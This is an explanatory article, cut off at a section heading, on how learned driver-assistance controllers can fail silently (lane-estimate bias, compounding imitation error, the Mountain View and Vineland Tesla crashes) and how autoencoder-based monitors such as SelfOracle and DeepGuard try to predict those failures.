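# Self-monitoring failures in learned driver-assistance and control systems

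## Learned driving controllers and the ways they fail

A learned driving controller uses a model trained on data, usually recordings of people driving, to steer, brake or plan a car's path. Its inputs are camera images, sometimes with radar or lidar (laser ranging) measurements, and its output is a steering angle, a pedal command or a short path for the car to follow. Some of these systems assist a driver who has to watch the road throughout, and others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Self-monitoring means detecting, during the drive, that the controller's own output is wrong or soon will be. A driver, backup controller or automatic stop needs some warning to take over from a failing controller, and there may be only a few seconds to do so.

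Carmakers and taxi operators are expanding both driver assistance and driverless services. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a whole-journey driver-assistance system in the United States, starting in selected Californian cities in December 2026. A month after that report, Walford described a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip and a Ford hands-free system intended for a $28,350 electric pickup.

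### From camera image to steering angle

Lane centring steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver when the car crosses a line, and lane keeping assist only nudges the car back from the edge.

A conventional lane-centring system runs a loop many times a second. A forward camera takes a picture. Software finds the lane markings in it, often with a neural network, and works out where those markings lie on the road. From their position it estimates how far the car sits from the lane's centre (e), the angle between the car's heading and the lane (ψ), and the curvature of the road ahead (κ). A simple textbook rule then gives the angle of the front wheels:

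δ = Lκ − k₁e − k₂ψ

Here L is the distance between the axles, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that engineers tune. If left is positive, Lκ makes the car follow the bend, while the other terms steer it back when it sits or points too far to the left. A motor turns the wheels, the car moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The steering is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it, and snow, worn paint or old lines left from roadworks can make those estimates wrong.

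This design is modular. Perception finds the lane, planning chooses the path (here, the middle of the lane), and control turns the path into wheel angles. Fuller systems add a module that predicts what other road users will do. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the modular approach gives each part a clear objective and makes failures fairly easy for engineers to interpret. Its weakness is in the connections between modules. For example, a perception module can do well on its own detection metric while losing information that the planner needed.

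An end-to-end controller replaces the chain with a model trained for the final driving task. The oldest kind maps camera images directly to steering commands. ALVINN, an early neural network, did this, and PilotNet later did the same on real roads with a modern image network. Engineers train such a network by behavioural cloning. They record a person driving, pair each image xₜ with the steering angle aₜ that the person chose, and adjust the network f until its outputs are close to the recorded angles, typically by minimising the average of (f(xₜ) − aₜ)². The training data has no lane labels, so the network has to learn the shape of the road from the images, which it can do because that shape predicts how the driver steered.

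More recent end-to-end systems usually output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and many keep an internal map of lanes, free space and other vehicles. This matters for self-monitoring because, as Guan and colleagues point out, software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the drivable area before the car follows it, whereas a steering command alone is hard to constrain and leaves the network little room to express uncertainty. They also warn that when a jointly trained system fails, engineers may struggle to find the part responsible.

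### Who has to notice a failure

The usual terms for dividing the work between car and driver come from *J3016* (2021), a document published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (any road that a person could manage). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in several ways, but the difference that matters here is who has to notice that something has gone wrong.

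At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed, but SAE International expects it to miss some objects and events. The driver therefore has to watch both the road and the system's behaviour, without waiting for an alert.

At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions and monitors its own performance. It must detect when it has broken down or is about to leave those conditions, and issue a takeover request early enough for a person to respond. The person can stop supervising but must remain reachable. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. The person must still notice some vehicle faults, such as a burst tyre, even if the system issues no request. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes the same division of responsibilities.

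At Level 4, the system detects the failure and deals with it, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable stop, so the occupant may be asleep. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) uses them too.

SAE International illustrates the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 with a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. In a Level 2 car, the driver sees the drift and corrects it or switches the system off, while in a Level 4 car the system has to detect the drift, steer against it and bring the car to a safe stop.

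SAE International defines driving automation levels by the roles expected of the driver and the system, regardless of what either does in practice. Calling a car Level 3 therefore means that its maker designed it to detect its own failures. How reliably it does so has to be tested, and what the law requires at each level is a separate question.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and visible lane markings. The domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or a single military base in daylight, below 25 miles per hour. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to monitor these limits and enforce them. SAE International sets no such requirement for Level 2 systems, which may keep steering outside their domain.

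Even at Level 3, it takes judgement to tell when a system has reached the boundary of its operating domain. In one of SAE International's examples, a motorway system that needs clear lane lines meets a short stretch where they are obscured, and it carries on by using a digital map and the vehicle in front. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system issues a takeover request. The software has to decide when conditions are bad enough to make that request. A car can also fail well inside its domain, so self-monitoring has to do more than check the domain.

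J3016 also uses the word "failure" more narrowly than a driver would. "System failure" excludes transient lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from a system's inherent design limits. If a Level 2 car briefly follows a seam of tar instead of a faded line and heads for the verge, no system failure has occurred under this definition, because every component is working as designed. The driver still has a failure to deal with, and if the system gives no alert, it is a silent failure. A dead camera can be much less dangerous if the system alerts the driver. In another of the document's examples, the system displays a malfunction message as it disengages, so the driver knows to steer.

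### Wrong outputs and misbehaving cars

To score a monitor, researchers need to know when the controller was failing. This is easy for a network that reads handwritten digits, since a person can look at the image and name the digit. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give two reasons why steering has no comparable reference answer. The best steering angle for a new situation is generally unknown, and even if it were known, nobody could fix in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. The right angle for a bend also depends on speed. Recorded human driving doesn't provide a reference answer either, because, as Guan and colleagues put it, a logged path is one driver's response to one situation. A car half a metre to the left of where that driver was may need a different path.

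Stocco and Calzana define failure at the level of the vehicle. A network misbehaves in a scenario if the system containing it "does not respect its requirements due to the outputs produced by" the network. The requirements can include comfort, such as not jerking the wheel, but their experiments count only collisions and departures from the road, which are easy to observe. Their driving simulator registers every contact between the car's body and anything other than the road surface.

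Whether a steering error becomes a misbehaviour can depend on whether the controller's next outputs correct it or add to it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with its heading one degree off moves sideways at about half a metre per second. If it has 0.9 metres to spare on that side and the heading isn't corrected, it crosses the line in a little under two seconds. If the controller corrects the heading after half a second, the car has moved only about 26 centimetres, which is unlikely to bother a passenger. A monitor that flags every doubtful steering angle will therefore often flag errors that don't matter.

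In open-loop testing, researchers replay recorded images and compare the model's output with what the human driver did. The output never moves the car, so these tests cannot show whether a controller recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests can, because the model's output moves a car, usually a simulated one, and so determines the next image.

Leaving the road is also a useful measure of failure because it means the same thing for every kind of car. In slides from 2017, SAE International listed "vehicle leaves the roadway" among the hazards of automated driving and noted that the hazards are the same at every level of automation.

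### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Once misbehaviour is defined, self-monitoring becomes the task of predicting it. A runtime monitor computes a score at each moment of the drive and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A higher score means the controller is less trustworthy. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the misbehaviour. An alarm half a second before the car leaves the road is correct but too late to be much use, so a fair test must require some lead time. Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm as correct only if it fell within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour.

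Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. One way to set it is to record scores during normal driving, fit a probability distribution to them, and pick the value that only a small fraction ε of normal scores exceeds. With an ε of 0.01 and ten frames a second, about 360 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of normal driving would score above the threshold. High scores tend to come in runs, so the driver would hear fewer than 360 alarms, but probably still too many.

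Here are invented counts for a monitor that scores 10,000 moments of driving, 100 of which come shortly before a misbehaviour.

| | Misbehaviour follows | No misbehaviour follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 80 of the 100 failing moments. It also raises an alarm at 495 of the 9,900 failure-free moments, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80 / 575, or about 14%, so about six in seven alarms are false. Precision is this low because failure-free moments outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1. If failures were ten times rarer and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 2%.

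Many papers summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen failing moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how rare failures are, which makes it useful for comparing monitors on the same test but a poor guide to what a driver would experience. One version of Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, reached an AUROC of 0.90 in simulated darkness and bad weather, yet only 33% of its alarms were right at one of the thresholds tested. About 8% of the moments in that test preceded a misbehaviour. The share is surely far smaller on ordinary roads, so a smaller proportion of alarms would be right.

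### Unusual, unsure and wrong

Researchers build these scores in different ways, and the scores often measure different things. Novelty detection checks whether the input is unlike the training data. An uncertainty estimate measures the model's uncertainty about its output. The driver cares whether the output is wrong, meaning that the car is about to make a driving error.

An unusual input, an uncertain model and a bad output can each occur without the others. A controller trained only in summer may steer correctly past a snow-covered field because the lane lines look the same. At a turn across oncoming traffic, waiting and creeping forward may both be safe, so a model that splits its probability between them is uncertain but not wrong. The dangerous combination is an ordinary-looking scene, a confident model and a bad output. Old lane markings that road crews failed to remove can cause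 this, since they look just like the markings in the training data. The training method can also cause it. If half of the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to match the average steers straight at it, and if the network outputs only a single steering angle, that output doesn't show that the drivers chose different sides.

Stocco and Calzana describe SelfOracle's score as a measure of the driving network's confidence. They compute it by checking how closely the camera image resembles the training images, without consulting the driving network, and they judge it by whether the car then crashes or leaves the road. If the monitor raises an alarm in heavy rain and the car drives on safely, it has correctly detected unfamiliar conditions but wrongly predicted a driving failure.

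## Why a controller can drift out of its lane without noticing

A lane-centring system steers by its own estimate of where the car is. If that estimate is off by a steady amount, the system holds the car off-centre while its readings look the same as they would if the car were centred. This can happen even when every component works and the camera image looks ordinary.

The argument has four premises: the controller corrects the estimated offset because it has no access to the true one, the steering loop works, the error in the estimate lasts long enough for the car to respond to it, and no other measurement in the car contradicts the estimate. Engineers can't avoid steering from an estimate, and they want the loop to work, so in practice the argument depends on how long the error lasts and what else the car measures.

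### How the car settles in the wrong place

Let y be the car's true offset from the lane's centre, with left positive, and suppose the software's estimate is y + b, where b is a constant bias. The textbook steering rule then becomes:

δ = Lκ − k₁(y + b) − k₂ψ

At speed v, and for small angles, the offset changes at a rate of vψ and the heading relative to the lane changes at a rate of v(δ/L − κ). Write z for y + b, the offset that the software works with. Combining these gives

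z″ + (k₂v/L)z′ + (k₁v²/L)z = 0

where each prime marks a rate of change over time. This is the equation of a damped spring, so z shrinks to zero and stays there. When z is zero, y = −b. The bias has dropped out of the equation, so the estimated offset follows the same curve as it would if a healthy system were bringing the car back to the centre.

A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If road crews repaint the lane but leave the old lines visible 0.9 metres to the right, and the camera detects the old lines, the software will estimate that a centred car is 0.9 metres too far left. The controller then steers right until the estimated error is zero, and better tuning would only make it reach that point sooner. The car is now 0.9 metres right of the true centre, with 5 centimetres of its body over the real line, and the system detects no error.

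### What would expose the error

Sudden errors are the easiest to catch. At 30 metres per second and ten frames a second, a car pointing one degree off its lane moves sideways by about 5 centimetres between frames. If the estimated offset jumps by 90 centimetres in one frame, the car can't have moved that far, and software that predicts each offset from the car's motion can reject the new value. It may reject a correct value, though, because the estimate also jumps when the system returns to the correct lane line after tracking a false one. If the same 90-centimetre error builds up over five seconds, it grows by less than 2 centimetres a frame, which is hard to tell from ordinary wandering within the lane.

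Lane width offers another check. If the software takes the centre to be midway between two detected lines and only one line is wrong, that line has to be off by 1.8 metres to shift the midpoint by 0.9 metres. The lane then measures 5.4 or 1.8 metres across instead of 3.6, and a simple limit on plausible widths catches the error. But if the software follows both old lines and they run parallel to the new ones, the width comes out right and the check passes.

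The system can easily detect a missing line and could alert the driver. But lines go missing often, so a designer may prefer to have the system continue with the remaining line and assume the usual lane width. An error of 0.9 metres in that line's position then moves the estimated centre by the full 0.9 metres, and the software has no measured width to check it against.

Errors in the other inputs tend to be detectable. If the software measures the offset correctly but misjudges the heading by one degree, the car settles with a steady heading reading of one degree. A car with that heading should drift steadily sideways, but the offset doesn't change, and software can detect the contradiction. A wrong curvature estimate leaves the car at a steady offset, which the system measures correctly. At a fork, however, the camera may follow a line that leads towards the exit. Offset and heading are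 then both measured from the same wrong line, so they agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

When a camera follows a pair of old lane lines that are normally spaced and diverge gradually from the real ones, the system may have no sign of the error unless it also has a detailed map or a second sensor. Either could contradict the camera, though the map could do so only if the car doesn't use the same lane lines to work out its position on it. A person looking through the windscreen might still see the problem.

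### Networks with no lane estimate

An end-to-end network that turns images into steering angles doesn't estimate the car's offset from the lane centre, but the car can still settle off-centre. On a given stretch of road, the network's steering angle exactly follows the road at some position y*. If the network steers back towards y* from either side, the car stays there. Training on people who keep to the middle should put y* near zero, but old lines or a seam of tar can move it. The car then settles off-centre as it would with a biased estimate, at y* instead of −b.

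Without explicit lane lines, software has less to check, because it can't measure lane width or compare the car's offset with its motion. It can flag a sudden change in the steering angle, but a legitimate swerve around a pothole causes the same change. A planned path is easier to check than a steering angle, but if the same network produces both the path and the map of the drivable area, one mistake may shift them together.

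A controller that learns from recorded drivers can also drift in a different way. Good drivers are rarely 0.9 metres off-centre, so their recordings contain few images of the road from there and few examples of how to steer back. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a small deviation brings the learner to situations that the expert seldom or never visited, where the learner is less accurate and its next action takes it further off course. Researchers call the change in what the learner sees "covariate shift" and the growth of its mistakes "compounding error".

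Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a controller makes T decisions during a drive and, in situations like those in its training data, has a chance ε of making a mistake at each one. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils all the remaining steps, about T − t of them. Adding up ε(T − t) over the whole drive gives roughly T²ε/2 bad steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes this growth to an inability to get back on track. If the controller always recovered within k steps, the total would be at most about kTε, which grows only in proportion to T.

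For example, a controller might make ten decisions a second and one mistake in every 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, and the worst-case formula gives about 18 bad steps. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions, and the formula gives about 1,800 bad steps, or three minutes of bad driving. If the controller recovered from each mistake within two seconds, the totals would be about 1 and 12 bad steps.

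It is less clear how close real driving comes to the worst case. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that behavioural cloning can't avoid the squared dependence in some problems, but lane keeping may be one of the easier ones, because a small turn of the wheel can usually correct a small drift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that behavioural cloning often works despite the bound, and cites Bojarski and colleagues' 2016 experiments in end-to-end driving as an example. It adds that if the network can reproduce the expert exactly, the error can go to zero, leaving nothing to compound.

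Steering is continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a controller learns continuous actions by imitation, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls is stable. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the imperfect controller and the vehicle. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. For a car, that would mean including recordings of recoveries from drift as well as smooth driving.

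Engineers have several ways to get such data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a 2024 analysis of how errors grow with task length, lists adding noise while recording the expert, who then has to correct for it. Another method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner drive, collects the expert's corrections for the situations the learner reaches, and retrains on them. DAgger has outperformed plain cloning in many experiments, though according to the 2024 analysis, the gains may have causes other than task length.

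These methods teach a controller to recover from a drift but give it no way to report one. Still, a monitor is more likely to catch compounding error than a biased estimate, because compounding error takes the car to places where the view is unlike the training data, and software can look for that. When a car follows a well-spaced pair of old lane lines, the view may stay fairly familiar the whole time.

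### How long the car takes to leave the lane

If the car points away from the lane by an angle θ, its side reaches the line after

t = s / (v sin θ)

where s is the room to spare. With 0.85 metres to spare and a speed of 30 metres per second, an error of one degree gives about 1.6 seconds. Half a degree gives 3.2 seconds.

The other simple case is a bend that the controller misses entirely. A car that drives straight on as the road curves away with radius R moves (vt)²/(2R) from its lane position in time t, so it reaches the line after

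t = √(2Rs) / v

On a bend of 1,000 metres radius, which is gentle enough for a motorway, the car leaves its lane in about 1.4 seconds. On a bend of 500 metres radius, it takes about 1 second. The sideways movement starts slowly. On the gentler bend, the car is only 11 centimetres out of place after half a second, so a monitor that waits for a clear deviation uses up over a third of the available time.

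These times are short compared with the four seconds' warning that Stocco and Calzana required of SelfOracle. To give that much warning of a lane crossing caused by a one-degree error, a monitor would have to raise the alarm more than two seconds before the car started to drift. It could do that only by recognising a risky situation.

Crossing a line doesn't always cause a crash. If there is an empty shoulder three metres wide, the car takes about 7 seconds to reach its far edge after a one-degree error, and about 3 seconds if it misses the 1,000-metre bend. If there is traffic in the neighbouring lane, the driver has to see the drift and turn the wheel in the shorter time before the car crosses the line. Researchers have studied this task in driving simulators.

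### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the car's data log, and its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), gives an unusually detailed record of a silent failure.

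The driver was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Its steering function, Autosteer, follows the lane markings and the vehicle directly ahead. At this location, a left-hand exit splits from the highway, and a paved triangle called a gore separates the two. The gore is 192 metres long and widens to 5.3 metres at the barrier. The car was in the lane just to the right of the gore.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to crash cushion | Speed | Steering-wheel angle | Distance to car ahead |
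|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 199 m | 103 km/h | 1.6° left | 26 m |
| 5.9 | 171 m | 103 km/h | 5.6° left | 25 m |
| 4.9 | 142 m | 102 km/h | 0.8° left | 25 m |
| 3.9 | 114 m | 100 km/h | 0.3° right | none detected |
| 2.9 | 86 m | 100 km/h | 1.1° right | none detected |
| 1.9 | 58 m | 105 km/h | 1.0° right | none detected |
| 0.9 | 28 m | 110 km/h | 3.8° left | none detected |

The log shows one brief turn to the left, 5.9 seconds before impact, which took the car into the gore. For the next few seconds the steering wheel stayed within about a degree of straight, much as it would in normal lane keeping. By 3.9 seconds before impact the car was roughly centred between the gore's two edge lines. The vehicle it had been following was still in the proper lane, so Autopilot no longer detected one ahead and began to accelerate towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph (121 km/h). The car hit the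 crash cushion at 71 mph (114 km/h).

The NTSB couldn't establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The gore's right-hand line, which also marked the edge of the car's lane, was worn and faded, while the left-hand one was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, or picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. Bright sunlight may have affected the camera, though investigators found that a person could easily see the lines.

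*Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), an account of the NTSB's findings, reports that the system was tracking both sides of its lane until about five seconds before impact, when it lost them and began following lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it acquired a "right high-confidence lane line" while near the middle of the gore. The timing is approximate, since the steering movement appears in the log slightly before the reported loss of the lines. But if the account is right, the software did register uncertainty briefly before it reported high confidence in the wrong lane. This is close to the biased-estimate argument, with the gore in place of the old road markings.

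A lane-width check might have helped here. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 2.5 metres across when the system acquired that line, while the narrowest traffic lane on this stretch was 3.5 metres.

The driver received no visual, audible or vibrating warning that the car was in the gore. Autosteer could display a message that it was unavailable if its camera or sensors supplied too little data, but its vision system still had lines to follow. The forward collision warning did not activate either, because Tesla had designed it to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. Earlier in the final 19 minutes of Autopilot use, the system had given two visual alerts about the driver's hands, one of which progressed to a sound. In these conditions, the first alert would come after three minutes without detectable force on the steering wheel, whether or not the car was steering correctly.

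The NTSB concluded that a phone game had most likely distracted the driver, who neither braked nor steered. On two earlier trips, on 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had also veered left, apparently near the same gore, and the driver had steered back within two seconds. The log had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from the driver's routine. Their inference is supported by a text message from 19 March, in which the driver complained that Autopilot had nearly hit the median "again". The controller made much the same error at least three times, and only the driver detected it the first two times.

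In a later lawsuit over the crash, a Tesla engineer testified that the system would follow clearly marked lane lines, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company's lawyers blamed a "faded and nearly obliterated" line. The two statements together describe the weakness fairly well, since the clearest lines on a road don't always mark the car's own lane.

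In June 2018, Tesla changed the software to alert the driver immediately if it detected no hands on the wheel and either detected an unusual lane line or found neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. The software could therefore use some signs of a lane error to trigger a warning. The NTSB said it was unknown whether the changes would have prevented this crash. By the approximate times above, the car had neither a lane nor a vehicle ahead for only about a second, so much would have depended on whether the software classed the gore's lines as unusual.

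### Vineland, 2026

Much less information is public about a more recent crash. At about 8:30 a.m. on 22 August 2026, a Tesla travelling south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an SUV in the northbound lanes. The SUV's driver died. 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026) reported that, according to police, the Tesla's driver had lost control.

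In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and lists its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The headline does not specify whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.

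Lambert describes the filing as redacted. Electrek, the news site that published Lambert's report, found that Tesla had withheld key details from filings on other crashes in the same series, including the account of what happened, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also describe how hard it is to learn much from the federal records.

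Carmakers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a report that the system was "engaged" doesn't establish that it caused the crash. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA counted 111 road departures after drivers had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, and another 145 on wet or otherwise slippery roads. A driver may also fall ill and press the accelerator while the system is engaged, which Electrek suggests may have happened in another crash in the series.

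A steering error is also possible. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in 2025, it cited 18 complaints and a handful of other reports alleging that cars using the system had entered opposing lanes or crossed double-yellow lines. But these are allegations about other roads, and some involve turns at junctions, so they are weak evidence about a car that crossed a grass median. Investigators would need a log of the steering, the driver's inputs and any alerts in the last few seconds, as the NTSB had at Mountain View, to tell whether the Vineland car failed silently.

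## Detecting roads and conditions unlike the training data

A monitor can check whether the scene ahead resembles the scenes in the training data, rather than checking the controller's estimate of where the car is. This approach, called novelty detection, assumes that a learned controller drives well in familiar conditions and less well in others. Its practical advantage is that engineers can build the monitor from recordings of ordinary driving, without examples of failures. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues point out that engineers can't collect examples of unexpected conditions in advance, and that if they could, they would use them to train a better controller.

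The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it:

1. An encoder reduces the image, which may have tens of thousands of pixel values, to a much shorter list of numbers.
2. A decoder redraws the image from that list.
3. During training, engineers show the network images of normal driving and adjust it until the redrawn images match the originals as closely as possible. The list is too short to hold every detail, so it ends up encoding what matters most for redrawing those images, such as the position of the road's edges.
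4. During a drive, software compares each camera image with its redrawn version. The mismatch is the reconstruction error, and a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene.

### ALVINN redraws the road

ALVINN, an early steering network, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units for steering directions. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to reproduce the input image as well as steer. Training took about three minutes and used several hundred images, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

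Pomerleau measured the match between the input image I and the redrawn image R by their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(IR) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here mean(IR) is the average of the pixel-by-pixel products, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in each image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Correlation does not depend on overall brightness and contrast, which can differ between the two images even when the scene is familiar. For example, if the network reconstructs a four-pixel image with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 at half brightness, as 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is still 1. If it reconstructs the image as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the brightness is right but the pattern is wrong, and the correlation is 0.

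The test was a quarter-mile drive that started on a single-lane path and ended on a two-lane street. Pomerleau compared the network's reconstruction error with its steering error, the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane street, which were both unlike the training images, the network reconstructed the scene badly and steered wrongly.

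The 0.92 correlation is striking, but it comes from one short drive over two very different kinds of road. Two errors that are both low on the first part and high on the second will correlate strongly, so the result is much weaker evidence that the score could pick out the bad moments within the single-lane stretch.

Pomerleau used the score in the Navlab test vehicle, which drove faster when the reconstruction error was low. A sharp rise in the error near a junction marked on a rough map confirmed that the car had reached it. The system could also run several networks in parallel, one trained on single-lane roads and another on two-lane roads, and steer with whichever reconstructed the current image most accurately. In this way the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph.

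Pomerleau attributed the method's success to a small network and a narrow range of training roads, which together prevented the network from reconstructing arbitrary images. The simplest case to analyze is a linear autoencoder with N hidden units. It keeps the N directions along which the training images vary most and discards everything else, so the reconstruction error measures the discarded part. The method can therefore miss an image that is far from every training image but differs from them only along those N directions, because the network discards nothing and the error is zero.

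*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, a 2025 analysis that builds on the same mathematics, finds that failures are more than an edge case and demonstrates them on real images. Modern driving systems also lack the narrowness that helped ALVINN. I expect an autoencoder trained on many kinds of road and weather to be better at redrawing scenes in general, including some it should flag.

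### SelfOracle

SelfOracle, which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues presented in 2019, applies the method to three newer steering networks in a driving simulator. Its autoencoder is separate from the steering network, and the only link between them is that both learn from the same sunny laps. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the image x and its redrawn version x′:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

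The sum runs over every pixel and colour, and W, H and C are the image's width, height and number of colour channels.

To set the alarm threshold, they fit a Gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers. It is a reasonable choice because, if each pixel's error roughly follows a normal distribution around zero, the sum of the squares roughly follows a Gamma distribution. For an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is

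F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the share of normal errors that the fitted curve places at or below e. In the paper's worked example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting false alarms 5% of the time puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065. Before making the comparison, SelfOracle averages the last few errors so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

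The test consisted of 72 simulations. Each of the three steering networks drove two laps of each of three tracks in eight conditions: normal, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. According to the paper's summary, SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The detailed results show that these figures don't all come from the same setting.

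| Chosen false-alarm rate | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Share of alarms correct, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

With scoring windows of about three seconds, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, more than drivers would tolerate. A rate of 0.2% means only two or three, but at that setting the system misses almost half of the misbehaviours.

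The 77% is for alarms raised more than four seconds ahead. The six-second figure comes from a separate analysis, in which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues moved the prediction window further back and were surprised that performance hardly fell. They caution that this may be partly due to their tracks, where the injected darkness and weather were designed to intensify gradually. A monitor that detects the first rain is counted as predicting a crash that happens once the rain is heavy. It would give much less warning if the car drove into a bank of dense fog, or out of a tunnel into low sun.

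These results are for a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for its compressed lists. The choice of model mattered a lot. At the 5% setting, a convolutional autoencoder predicted under 4% of misbehaviours, and a network that predicted each frame from the preceding ones predicted 10%. Their AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.92, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.92, so they ranked dangerous moments above safe ones nearly as well, but their scores rarely crossed the threshold. Fitting a threshold to normal driving controls false alarms there but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect misbehaviours.

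### DeepGuard and a re-test of SelfOracle

SelfOracle was designed to trigger a response, but the response itself was left for later work. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) added one. It uses much the same autoencoder method in the same simulator, and acts more forcefully as the reconstruction error rises. The car keeps driving when the error is just above 0.05, gives a lane departure warning from 0.055, and slows down from 0.059. At 0.069, it brakes to a stop and hands control to the driver. Most of the collisions had occurred above this threshold.

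DeepGuard's best version predicted 80%, 84% and 94% of misbehaviours on the three steering networks, with false-alarm rates of about 9% to 15% in altered conditions. The responses then prevented 88% to 91% of the misbehaviours it predicted. Multiplying these rates gives about 71% to 85% of all misbehaviours prevented. That is a good result for a simulator, but stopping abruptly in fog on a motorway would itself be dangerous.

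Hussain and colleagues also report that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle. I don't put much weight on this because the two systems weren't tested on the same data. Their SelfOracle figures are identical to those in the original paper, while DeepGuard's come from a new set of recordings.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) provides a more informative comparison by re-testing SelfOracle on 265 failures with different causes. Some happened in severe weather or darkness and some in milder weather. The rest happened on a familiar road in sunny weather, after the researchers had deliberately given the steering network defects of the kind that poor training causes. The table gives the share of failures that SelfOracle predicted.

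| Cause of failure | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Milder weather | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Faulty network, sunny road | 82% | 49% | 41% |

The most important result is in the last row, where a monitor that looks only at the scene predicts some failures on a familiar road. This is probably because a faulty network takes the car off course before it leaves the road, which gives the camera an unfamiliar view. That would explain why detection is good one second ahead and falls by half at three seconds. At one second, the monitor would be detecting the drift itself, which leaves little time to correct it.

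This is not a fully independent replication, because two of the authors had also worked on SelfOracle and the simulator is the same. But they found a weakness in their own earlier method, which makes the finding more believable.

### Density scores and real roads

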